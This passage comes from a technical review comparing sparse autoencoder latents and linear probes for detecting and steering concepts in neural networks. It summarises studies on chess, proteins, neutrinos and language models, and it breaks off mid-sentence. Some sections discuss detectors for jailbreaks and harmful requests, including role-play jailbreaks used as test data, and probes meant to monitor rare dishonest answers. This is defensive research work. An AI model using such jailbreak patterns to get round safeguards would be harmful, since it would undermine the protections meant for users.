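- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in positions that exemplify the concept, trained on some of those positions. If the concept is useful, its choices should improve on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The vector had to be easier to rebuild from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

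A concept that passes the novelty filter is less typical of the sampled human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but some people may still know the idea.

Four grandmasters then set out to learn the concepts. Each tried puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

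| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

Each concept had four puzzles, so these percentages are out of 12 puzzles per round for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

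One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero's bishop move provokes a pawn advance, and the bishop then retreats. The advance creates a weakness that makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square instead. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. For another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

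The gains are encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or studying any of AlphaZero's games might have helped. In the experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero, training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than training on examples of the concept, which is better evidence that the examples share something that can be learned.

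In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, journal version), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues say that the concepts they found in AlphaZero are difficult to label without oversimplifying. They describe one only roughly, as manoeuvres of pieces across the whole board. A concept can therefore be real, in the sense that another player can learn it from examples and use it in new positions, even if nobody has named it.

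An unnamed SAE latent could be tested in a similar way, by having people study examples on which it fires and then try to pick out new ones. In the sciences, an unnamed latent can also suggest an experiment. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) use latents of protein models to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found latents for known stabilising features of small antibodies, such as disulfide bonds. It also found amino acids that nobody had linked to stability, which remain candidates until someone tests them.

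### Degrees of membership

A yes-or-no label for "bird" is the same for a robin and a penguin, although people consider the robin more typical. Suppose a latent has a value of 8 on "robin", 5 on "hawk", 1 on "penguin" and 0 on "chair". With a firing threshold of 0 it matches the label perfectly, and with a threshold of 2 it misses the penguin. Neither result shows that the latent ranks the birds in the same order as people do, but a rank correlation with people's typicality ratings would.

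The typicality experiment described earlier, from an August 2026 study by Bolik and colleagues, used rank correlations for sets of latents, so it does not show whether a single "bird" latent fires more strongly on typical birds. The poor match with human ratings may not be due to the SAE, since similarities between the raw activations also reflect typicality poorly.

Their second experiment changed the meaning of a phrase in small steps. They started with sentences such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives, and recorded the active latents at the noun each time. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the original latents to stay active and new ones for "yellow" to join them. SAEs trained on artificial activations mostly behaved this way if they had enough latents. To measure departures from it, Bolik and colleagues calculated the share of lost latents:

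$$R=\frac{|S_{\text{noun}}\setminus S_{\text{phrase}}|}{|S_{\text{noun}}|}$$

Here $S_{\text{noun}}$ is the set of latents active on the plain noun, and $S_{\text{phrase}}$ is the set active on the same noun after the adjectives. If 50 latents are active on "shovel" and 30 of them stay active on it in "yellow shovel", the fraction lost, $R$, is 0.40. Across 200 nouns, $R$ was typically between 0.20 and 0.60 and grew with the number of adjectives.

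Some of these latents had only dropped below their threshold. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. At the noun, about 80% of those had values close to zero before thresholding, rather than strongly negative ones. Absorption by a latent for "yellow shovel" could explain other losses, but Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern.

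The model may still have represented the shovel. Some lost latents may have responded to a noun directly after "a", or to the word that was likely to come next, and adding an adjective changes both. TopK SAEs also limit how many latents can be active, so once that limit is reached, each new latent displaces another. But the experiment shows that a match found on plain nouns may fail on ordinary phrases, even though the label "shovel" is still correct.

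### Labels written by a language model

When no concept set covers a latent, researchers often ask a language model to describe the latent from examples on which it fires. Simon and Zou did this for 1,200 protein latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each latent, they gave Claude the database entries of about 40 proteins, the latent's highest value on each protein and the positions where it fired. The examples covered the range from no activity to the maximum. Claude then used its description to predict the latent's highest value on other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.72, and for the Nudix latent it was 0.98.

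These correlations show that the descriptions generalise to new proteins, but the test was easier than ordinary use. The new proteins covered the same wide range of activity, whereas a specialised latent does not fire on most proteins. An overly broad description would produce many more false positives in a random sample. The test also required predicting only how strongly a latent fires somewhere in a protein, so a description could do well without identifying the right amino acids.

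A description can also be broad enough to cover whatever the latent responds to. Claude's summary for latent 4616 mentions glycine, an amino acid, in the repeats of collagen and in motifs that bind the molecule GTP. The latent could be responding to one pattern that occurs in both places, or to two unrelated patterns. A description that lists both places would predict the latent well in either case, so a high correlation wouldn't show which is true.

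Human descriptions have the same weakness if they come from a few striking examples. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained SAEs on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, with one group of latents meant to capture what distinguishes good lines of play from worse ones and another meant to capture what they share. From hand-picked boards with strong activity, he tentatively linked one latent to protecting pieces and another to threats by rooks. But a probe that used the first group to tell good lines from worse ones had an F1 score of only 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the second, so the evidence that these are planning concepts is thin. Poupart also warns that automated descriptions add another black box, and wants people to stay involved where interpretation requires expertise.

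A description written from a latent's activity is a hypothesis about that latent, so it would be circular to call the description a human concept and then report that the latent matches it. To get an independent concept set, researchers can fix the wording first and then have people label new examples without seeing the latent's values. The examples should include near misses and cases where the latent is inactive, which could also reveal absorption. Either the latent or a probe trained on a separate part of the new labels can then fail the test.

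## Features and probes compared as concept detectors

Researchers can use labelled examples of a concept to compare probes and SAE latents directly. They train a probe on the activations, build a second detector from SAE latents, and test which one detects the concept better in new examples.

The dense probe starts with an advantage because it can use every number in the activation and is trained to fit the label. But if each latent stands for one meaningful concept, a detector built from a few latents has fewer ways to fit noise or a misleading cue, so it might do better when examples are few, labels are wrong, or the test texts come from a new source.

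### 113 tasks and a practitioner's toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test, on their 113 yes-or-no text tasks. They used Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. They took the activation at the last token of each text from layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. For each task, they built the k-sparse probes described earlier from the $k$ latents whose average values differed most between the positive and negative training texts.

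In preliminary runs, SAE probes improved when they used more latents ($k$) and when the SAE had more active latents, while dictionary size hardly mattered. The researchers therefore used the least sparse SAE at each of three sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents), with $k$ set to 16 or 128. They made these choices after looking at test scores, which if anything favours the SAE probes.

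The SAE probes were compared with five methods that work on the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour rule, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. With so many methods on both sides, one of the SAE probes will win some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, as a practitioner might before seeing the test results, and then measured its AUROC on the test data. They did this once with only the five ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUROC shows how much a practitioner gains from having the SAE probes available.

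Having an extra method to choose from can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation but 0.88 on test. The practitioner picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score and loses 0.02 on the test data.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training texts | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | SAE probes chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight loss on average |
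| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | Same | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive texts | Same | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful gain at any level |
| Changed distribution | Altered test texts for 8 tasks | Same | Logistic regression usually did better |

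The last two conditions needed a one-to-one comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and would have been a poor guide for choosing a method. With the smallest training sets, the practitioner often picked an SAE probe, mainly because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the probes directly, logistic regression still had the higher average in every condition. This comparison addresses the possible objection that adding several SAE probes at once gives them more chances to look good on the validation data by accident. The team also found no overall advantage for SAE probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from another collection, but didn't repeat the test with altered texts on that model.

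### A latent that recognises only the English phrase

Latents were expected to do especially well on the altered texts. For three tasks the researchers changed the language, for three they altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and for two they used existing "extreme" versions of the test.

The "living room" task shows how a latent can fail. Latent 122774 separated the English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on the French ones. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The description "mentions of living rooms" had looked right because nothing in the English data distinguished the idea of a living room from the English phrase.

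Another possible cause was that the SAE probes included irrelevant latents. Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight best latents for three of these tasks and had OpenAI's o1 rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. For "living room", the lowest-ranked latent was described as responding to laboratory equipment. Using only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but the task about politicians needed all eight. These gains are small compared with the drop from familiar to altered texts, so they mostly attribute the drop to the latents themselves.

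### Latents that exposed bad data

Latents were more helpful for finding faults in the labelled datasets. In a task of telling human texts from ChatGPT's, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last character of each text and found that ChatGPT's texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another latent scored about 0.99 in each of three tasks on the topic of news reports because it responded to text length.

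The second kind of fault was wrong labels. CoLA is a collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many of the labels, and in those cases the label was often wrong. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label for 25% of them. Native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the models may be too strict.

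The researchers then showed that logistic regression could find the same faults. Most of the sentences labeled grammatical that it classified as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical, including the one about tobacco. When they ran the probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed its cue just as clearly.

On the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, the latent was right more often than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was well ahead of logistic regression. This makes sense because the two probes were trained on the faulty labels, whereas the labels were used only to pick the latent. But on all sentences together, the three detectors and CoLA's own labels were about equally accurate. If 25 of 100 sentences have wrong labels, CoLA is right on 75, and a latent that is right on 15 of those 25 must be wrong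 on 15 of the others to match that total. The latent was therefore useful for finding suspicious labels, even though it was no more accurate overall at classifying sentences as grammatical.

### Reading the whole text instead of its last token

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons. They used each latent's maximum value across the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only its value at the last token.

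Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also found that SAE features beat ordinary probes, this time on jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse), harmful prompts and toxic comments in several languages. Classifiers built on SAE features from Gemma 2 models reached macro F1 scores above 0.8, where macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. They often did better than both a probe on the activations and a classifier based on weighted word counts. Features from the middle layers usually worked best. The design differs from the main test by Kantamneni and colleagues in nearly every respect:

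| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the SAE detector reads | The last token | Every token, with each latent's values added up |
| Latents used | 16 or 128 | All of them |
| Latent values | Actual strengths | 1 if the sum exceeds 1, otherwise 0 |
| What the rival probe reads | The last token | The last token |
| Tasks | 113 varied tasks | Mostly safety-related tasks |

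The SAE detector in the second design reads the whole text, while the probe reads only one token. If the only insult in a 200-token comment is the third word, the SAE detector's sum includes any latents that fired on it. The probe can detect the insult only if the model has carried that information forward to the final token. Some of the SAE detector's advantage may therefore come from reading more of the text rather than from the SAE.

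A fair rival would also read every token. Kantamneni and colleagues built one that learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ is the direction the probe reads there. On a random sample of their tasks, last-token SAE probes beat last-token baselines only 2.2% of the time. SAE probes that took each latent's highest value over the text beat the same baselines 19.6% of the time. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either one token or all of them, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

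They also tried converting latent values to on or off, as Gallifant and colleagues had done, which made the SAE probes worse. Those probes used only 128 latents, so the conversion could still help a classifier that uses all of them. But such a classifier has tens of thousands of inputs, and its success doesn't show that any particular latent matches "toxic".

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

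In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose one task that matters for safety, detecting when a user asks a chat model for something harmful. The label depended only on the request, so a harmful prompt was labeled harmful even if the model complied.

They trained detectors on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a role, to some harmful prompts. They also made hard negatives by wrapping a harmful text in a harmless task, such as asking how many words it contains. The test set used other prompt collections, two jailbreaks not seen in training, and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and this test set 3,850.

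| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Could not fit even the training prompts | Below the dense probe, though close to it in some cases after chat training |
| Several latents | Five closed most of the gap, and about 20 fitted the training prompts | Clearly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Lost about 0.002 | Lost 0.048 |

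The original SAEs had been trained on web text and similar material, so they might have lacked latents for conversations. Smith and colleagues trained them further on chats, which reduced the probe's loss on reconstructions from 0.048 to 0.039 and closed about half the gap between single latents and the dense probe. Training new SAEs on chats alone, or resetting some latents before the extra training, made little difference.

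The researchers had expected the opposite, with the dense probe learning misleading cues and a few good latents carrying over to new jailbreaks. The dense probe did so well that the test couldn't have shown an advantage for the latents, but it did show that they performed worse.

The result also contrasts with that of Wang and colleagues, whose probes failed badly on new collections of harmful requests. Smith and colleagues included hard negatives and used the SAE to help clean their data. One of the latents that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and several other formatting differences before the comparison. They think they might never have noticed the question marks with probes alone, so the SAE probably contributed to the dense probe's high score.

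### Training with a handful of positive examples

A monitor for rare misbehaviour may have to learn from a few confirmed cases and thousands of normal ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested 13 types of probe in this situation, four of them built on SAE latents. They used spam emails with Gemma 2 9B, and a benchmark of honest and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B. They compared training on all the negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The table shows how much AUROC the extra negatives added, averaged over the five best types of probe:

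| Test | 1 to 10 positives | 50 to 150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.011 |

The extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce, but barely helped on text messages, where the probes even caught less spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

These averages measure the value of the negatives, not how SAE probes compare with dense ones. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote additional spam emails based on the few real ones. The SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many positives, whereas ordinary linear probes levelled off and probes based on similarity to the average positive example got much worse.

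The SAE probes in this study used 1,024 latents, which is too many to show whether the model has a latent for spam. Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out a weakness in choosing latents by the gap in average values, a method they took from Kantamneni and colleagues. A latent that averages 50 on spam and 45 on other emails has a gap of 5 and ranks above one that averages 2 and 0, although the second may be the better detector. With only one positive example, the average on the positives is the latent's value on that email, which may reflect the email's other content rather than spam.

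### A neutrino model with no latent for its own errors

One case with measured labels comes from physics. IceCube is a detector in the Antarctic ice that records faint flashes of light from neutrinos, and the model PolarBERT estimates the direction each neutrino came from. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the model's final summary of each event, a vector of 256 numbers.

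Their criteria for a match were much stricter than those in most studies of language models. They searched for latents on one set of events and tested them on another. They then repeated the test on positive and negative events matched for brightness, number of light pulses and direction, so that a latent couldn't pass just by tracking one of these. Finally, they looked for counterparts to these latents in SAEs trained with other random seeds.

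A few latents passed. The best one responds to bright events with little noise and had an AUROC of 0.91, which fell to 0.79 after matching. All four SAEs had a similar latent, and it passed the full test in three of them. Most of the 1,024 latents matched none of the listed concepts.

A linear probe predicted whether the model's estimate of direction would be far off, with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for this. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the latents had to pass the matched test, while the probe was scored on ordinary held-out events. Part of the probe's score may come from brightness, which the matched test controls for.

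It is also doubtful that the error should have its own latent. An estimate can be poor because the event was dim, the noise was high, or the light formed an awkward pattern. A probe can add up these warning signs. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a new output for PolarBERT to predict the error, it relied on the latent for bright, clean events and on related ones. The SAE had isolated some features that help predict the error, though it had no latent for the error itself.

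### Does a lost contest mean that the latents are wrong?

Since a latent is a linear classifier, a dense probe with enough examples should do at least as well on data like its training set, even if the SAE is perfect. Good latents can score much lower than the probe when the label covers several of the model's concepts. Suppose a model represents four kinds of harmful request separately, the SAE has a perfect latent for each, and each kind makes up a quarter of the positives. Each latent then has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so its AUROC is 0.625 by the formula used for Othello. A probe that adds up the four directions scores 1.0.

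Combining the four latents would also give 1.0 in this example, so adding latents to the sparse probe is a useful check. In the DeepMind study, a handful of latents did close most of the gap on familiar prompts. They fell behind again on unfamiliar ones, which the example can't explain unless the new prompts contained a fifth kind of request. Smith and colleagues consider several explanations and suspect a mixture of them:

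- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. It would then be surprising that the dense probe generalised so well.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, for instance because of absorption.
- Directions that matter may be missing from the dictionary.
- The SAE may represent misleading cues just as neatly as real ones, in which case a small number of latents is no protection against them.

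The probe on reconstructions gives some evidence that the SAE's reconstructions are missing information. The probe could use everything the SAE had preserved, in any combination, and still lost 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. It lost almost nothing on familiar prompts, so an SAE can look complete in the usual tests and still lack information that matters elsewhere. In the neutrino model, the SAE reproduced 99.4% of the variance in the activations, so lost information is a less likely explanation there, though the missing 0.6% could include a faint but important signal.

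Sam Marks, the first author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that these comparisons don't test SAEs at all. In his view, even an SAE that split every activation into understandable latents, with nothing left over, might not produce better detectors than dense probes. The comparisons test whether a detector generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. That hypothesis may be false, and if so, it would be false for any interpretation method. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a network's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

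Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that he would have been content with latents that performed nearly as well as the dense probe. A large gap suggests to him that the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because it was not trained well enough or because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts. People also want to detect harmful intent, so a tool that does this worse is less useful whatever the reason. He added that his doubts about SAEs came from many results, including failures at steering and at removing knowledge from models.

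The two positions are largely compatible. When a probe detects a concept better than the latents do, that is fair evidence about usefulness, because someone who needs a detector for a known concept should train a probe. It is weak evidence about whether the latents describe the model correctly. In the discussion of the DeepMind study, one reader imagined that the model has its own notion of harm, which agrees with the benchmark's notion in most but not all cases. The probe would learn the benchmark's notion and would therefore outscore a latent that represents the model's notion. To tell the two notions apart, the reader suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the benchmark's label.

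The choice of layer may also put latents at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used a single layer for all tasks, the one where ordinary probes did best. If a model represents a concept clearly at layer 12 but only faintly at layer 20, a dense probe at layer 20 can combine the faint signals, but a few latents can't. Defenders of the study accept this in principle but expect the effect to be small. The neutrino model shows that it can be large for a single concept. No latent in the final layer passed the tests for an event's depth in the ice, but an SAE on layer 2 had one with an AUROC of 0.986. A fairer comparison would use validation data to choose the layer separately for probes and latents.

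Better SAEs could also narrow the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that wasn't statistically significant. Naihin and Stambler's cosine encoder, which improved one-latent probes, came later and wasn't included in these comparisons.

### Known and unknown concepts

All these comparisons start with a concept that someone has already named and labelled, which is what probes are designed for. SAEs need no labels, so their advantage may be in finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. In the same discussion as Marks, Tom McGrath argued that unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new from a model. Nanda agreed that most of the impressive uses of SAEs so far are in discovery, but was unsure whether that justifies making them the field's main focus. After their study,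 Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

The question marks in the DeepMind data are a good example of discovery, because nobody had a label for "contains a question" and a glance at the strongest latents was enough to find the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults with ordinary probes, but a probe gives only one direction, which may mix several cues. If the misleading cue is only the third most important, the texts with the highest probe scores may not reveal it, whereas the SAE may list it as a separate latent. Other methods can also work well for discovery, though. Marks reports that a simple search by meaning did well in a game where teams looked for a hidden flaw in a model.

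Discovered latents still need checking. For example, some latents in the neutrino model varied smoothly with the event's direction, a pattern the researchers hadn't set out to find, but none passed the test on matched events. Once people have named a discovered concept, they can label examples of it and train a probe on them, and the probe will probably detect the concept better than the original latent.

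Marks thinks sparse features are most useful when people know about a misleading cue but can't collect examples that separate it from the real concept. He and his colleagues had studied a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. They read descriptions of the latents involved and switched off those related to gender, without using any examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks agrees that this is a reason to be less confident in the method on harder tasks, but he doesn't think it answers the general argument. Another participant doubted that such cases are common, since anyone willing to put so much effort into interpreting latents could spend it on collecting better examples instead.

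## What happens when the feature or the probe direction is changed

A latent and a probe can pick out exactly the same basketball texts and still have different effects on the model's output when researchers change them. One may detect a word that no longer affects the output, while the other detects a signal that shapes what the model writes next. Researchers test for this difference by removing or amplifying each direction in the activation and seeing how the output changes. The edited-image tests of Klotz and colleagues couldn't show it because they changed only the input.

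### Ablation and steering step by step

Ablation switches a latent off:

1. Run the model on a text up to the SAE's layer, and encode each activation $x$ to get the latent values $z$.
2. Compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, which is the part of the activation that the SAE misses.
3. Set the value $z_j$ of the chosen latent to zero and decode the rest.
4. Add $e$ back, so that nothing else changes.
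5. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to subtracting the latent's own contribution:

$$x' = x - z_j d_j$$

Some researchers replace $z_j$ with the latent's average value instead of zero. Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction, $x' = x + \alpha d_j$. A variant called clamping sets the latent to a fixed value $\alpha$, so $x' = x + (\alpha - z_j)\,d_j$.

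A probe has no latent value to set to zero. Researchers scale its direction to a unit vector $u$ and remove everything the activation contains along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

These two kinds of removal can differ even if $u$ and $d_j$ are identical. Suppose a latent has a value of 4 and the rest of the activation adds 2 along the same direction. Ablating the latent leaves the 2, whereas removing the direction eliminates all 6. Ablating a latent also has no effect where it is inactive. For example, if another latent has absorbed the word "short", ablating a "starts with S" latent can't affect that word, but removing the probe's direction can.

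### Why good detection doesn't settle the effect

In the earlier example of an activation $(y, y)$, a probe that reads the first number suggests that raising it will raise the model's output. If the model uses only the second number, changing the first has no effect. Testing the probe on ordinary text would not reveal the mistake, because the two numbers are always equal there.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an edit moves activations in a direction along which ordinary inputs don't vary, then statistics on ordinary inputs can't determine the size of the effect or even its sign, unless one makes further assumptions about the model. The missing information is in the gradient $\nabla F$, which describes how the output $F$ responds to a tiny change in each number of the activation. The estimated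 effect of an edit $\Delta(x)$ is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\right]$$

For an ablation, $\Delta(x)$ is $-z_j d_j$ at each token. One backward pass through the model per prompt is enough to compute it.

The tests covered GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding numbers. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Linear probes were right in only 17 to 35% of cases.

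A prediction of zero counted as an error, so the probes' low score doesn't mean that they usually predicted an effect in the wrong direction. These probes read only the last token, while an ablation changes the latent at almost every token. For about a third of the selected latents on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient showed an effect but the probes predicted almost none, mostly because those latents never fired on the last token.

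In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a standard discovery method had ranked first hardly changed the probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd was a much smaller edit, but it raised the probability to 0.403. They picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

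The gradient usually predicted the sign of the effect when the researchers steered a latent at a scale set by its highest observed value. But at five times that strength, the estimate was off by more than half for most latents.

### AxBench tests detection and steering together

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to test both tasks on the same concepts. They used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts.

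To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten general instructions per concept and changed its activations at 14 strengths as it answered. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

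The averages over the two models and four layers were:

| Method | How it uses labels | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Averages the two groups | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Trains on them | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent with the best training AUROC | Chooses the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
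| Word counts | Trains on them | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent with the matching description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | Trains on the positives | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | Trains on the positives | not tested | 0.615 |

The methods rank very differently at detection and steering. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but second from last of the twelve methods tested for steering, behind the SAE latents. This fits the difference between filters and patterns, since a probe's weights include corrections for noise that are useless or harmful when added to an activation. The difference in means did better than the SAE latents at both tasks, but its lead in steering was small in the later layers (0.158 versus 0.140 in layer 31 of the 9B model).

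Using labels instead of automatic descriptions to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. So the dictionaries often contained a good detector that the descriptions had missed, but steering with it was no better at producing the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that some of the poor results come from the descriptions, which tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract meanings.

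The steering scores are low in absolute terms. An answer scores at least 1 overall if it gets at least 1 on all three ratings, and 0 otherwise, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six got at least 1 on all three. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions.

The detection scores also need some caution. Counting words gave an AUROC of 0.914 without using the model's activations, so most of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

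### Latents that read and latents that write

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They give each latent two scores based on the 20 tokens (words or word pieces) that its decoder direction promotes most directly. For the input score, they take the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly and calculate what share of them are in this list. For the output score, which needs no labelled examples, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-ranked token from the list becomes.

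In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in the early layers and high output scores in the later ones, and few latents scored high on both. Latent 9508 in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Latent 8827 in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and amplifying it made the model produce a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

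The "school" example suggests why a good detector of a word can be poor at making the model write that word. A language model predicts the next token, so strengthening the signal that the current word is "primary" makes "school" likely to come next, rather than "primary" itself. Similarly, a latent for "contact" that scored well on both measures made the model write "lenses".

They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9B model and kept only latents with high output scores:

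| Latents or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench run | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they filtered anything. In layer 31, the rerun raised the score by 0.247, and the strictest filter added another 0.083. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the change between runs. Scores from different AxBench studies are therefore hard to compare, and the other methods might also have scored higher in a rerun.

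The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while ReFT-r1's score covers all the concepts. The filter is useful for finding latents that can steer, but it doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept whose latent was filtered out.

Two other papers also suggest that steering depends on how latents are chosen. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose latents by a measure called Δ Token Confidence, and this raised AxBench-style steering scores on all three models tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that choosing latents mainly by statistics is not the best method for steering.

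### Latents matched to Stack Exchange tags

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026), a reply to AxBench, changed the concepts as well as the latents. It replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each post, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of tokens on which a latent fired and treated the latent as a yes-or-no detector of the tag. They therefore needed the tags both to name the latents and to choose them.

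They scored the matches with a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common the tag is:

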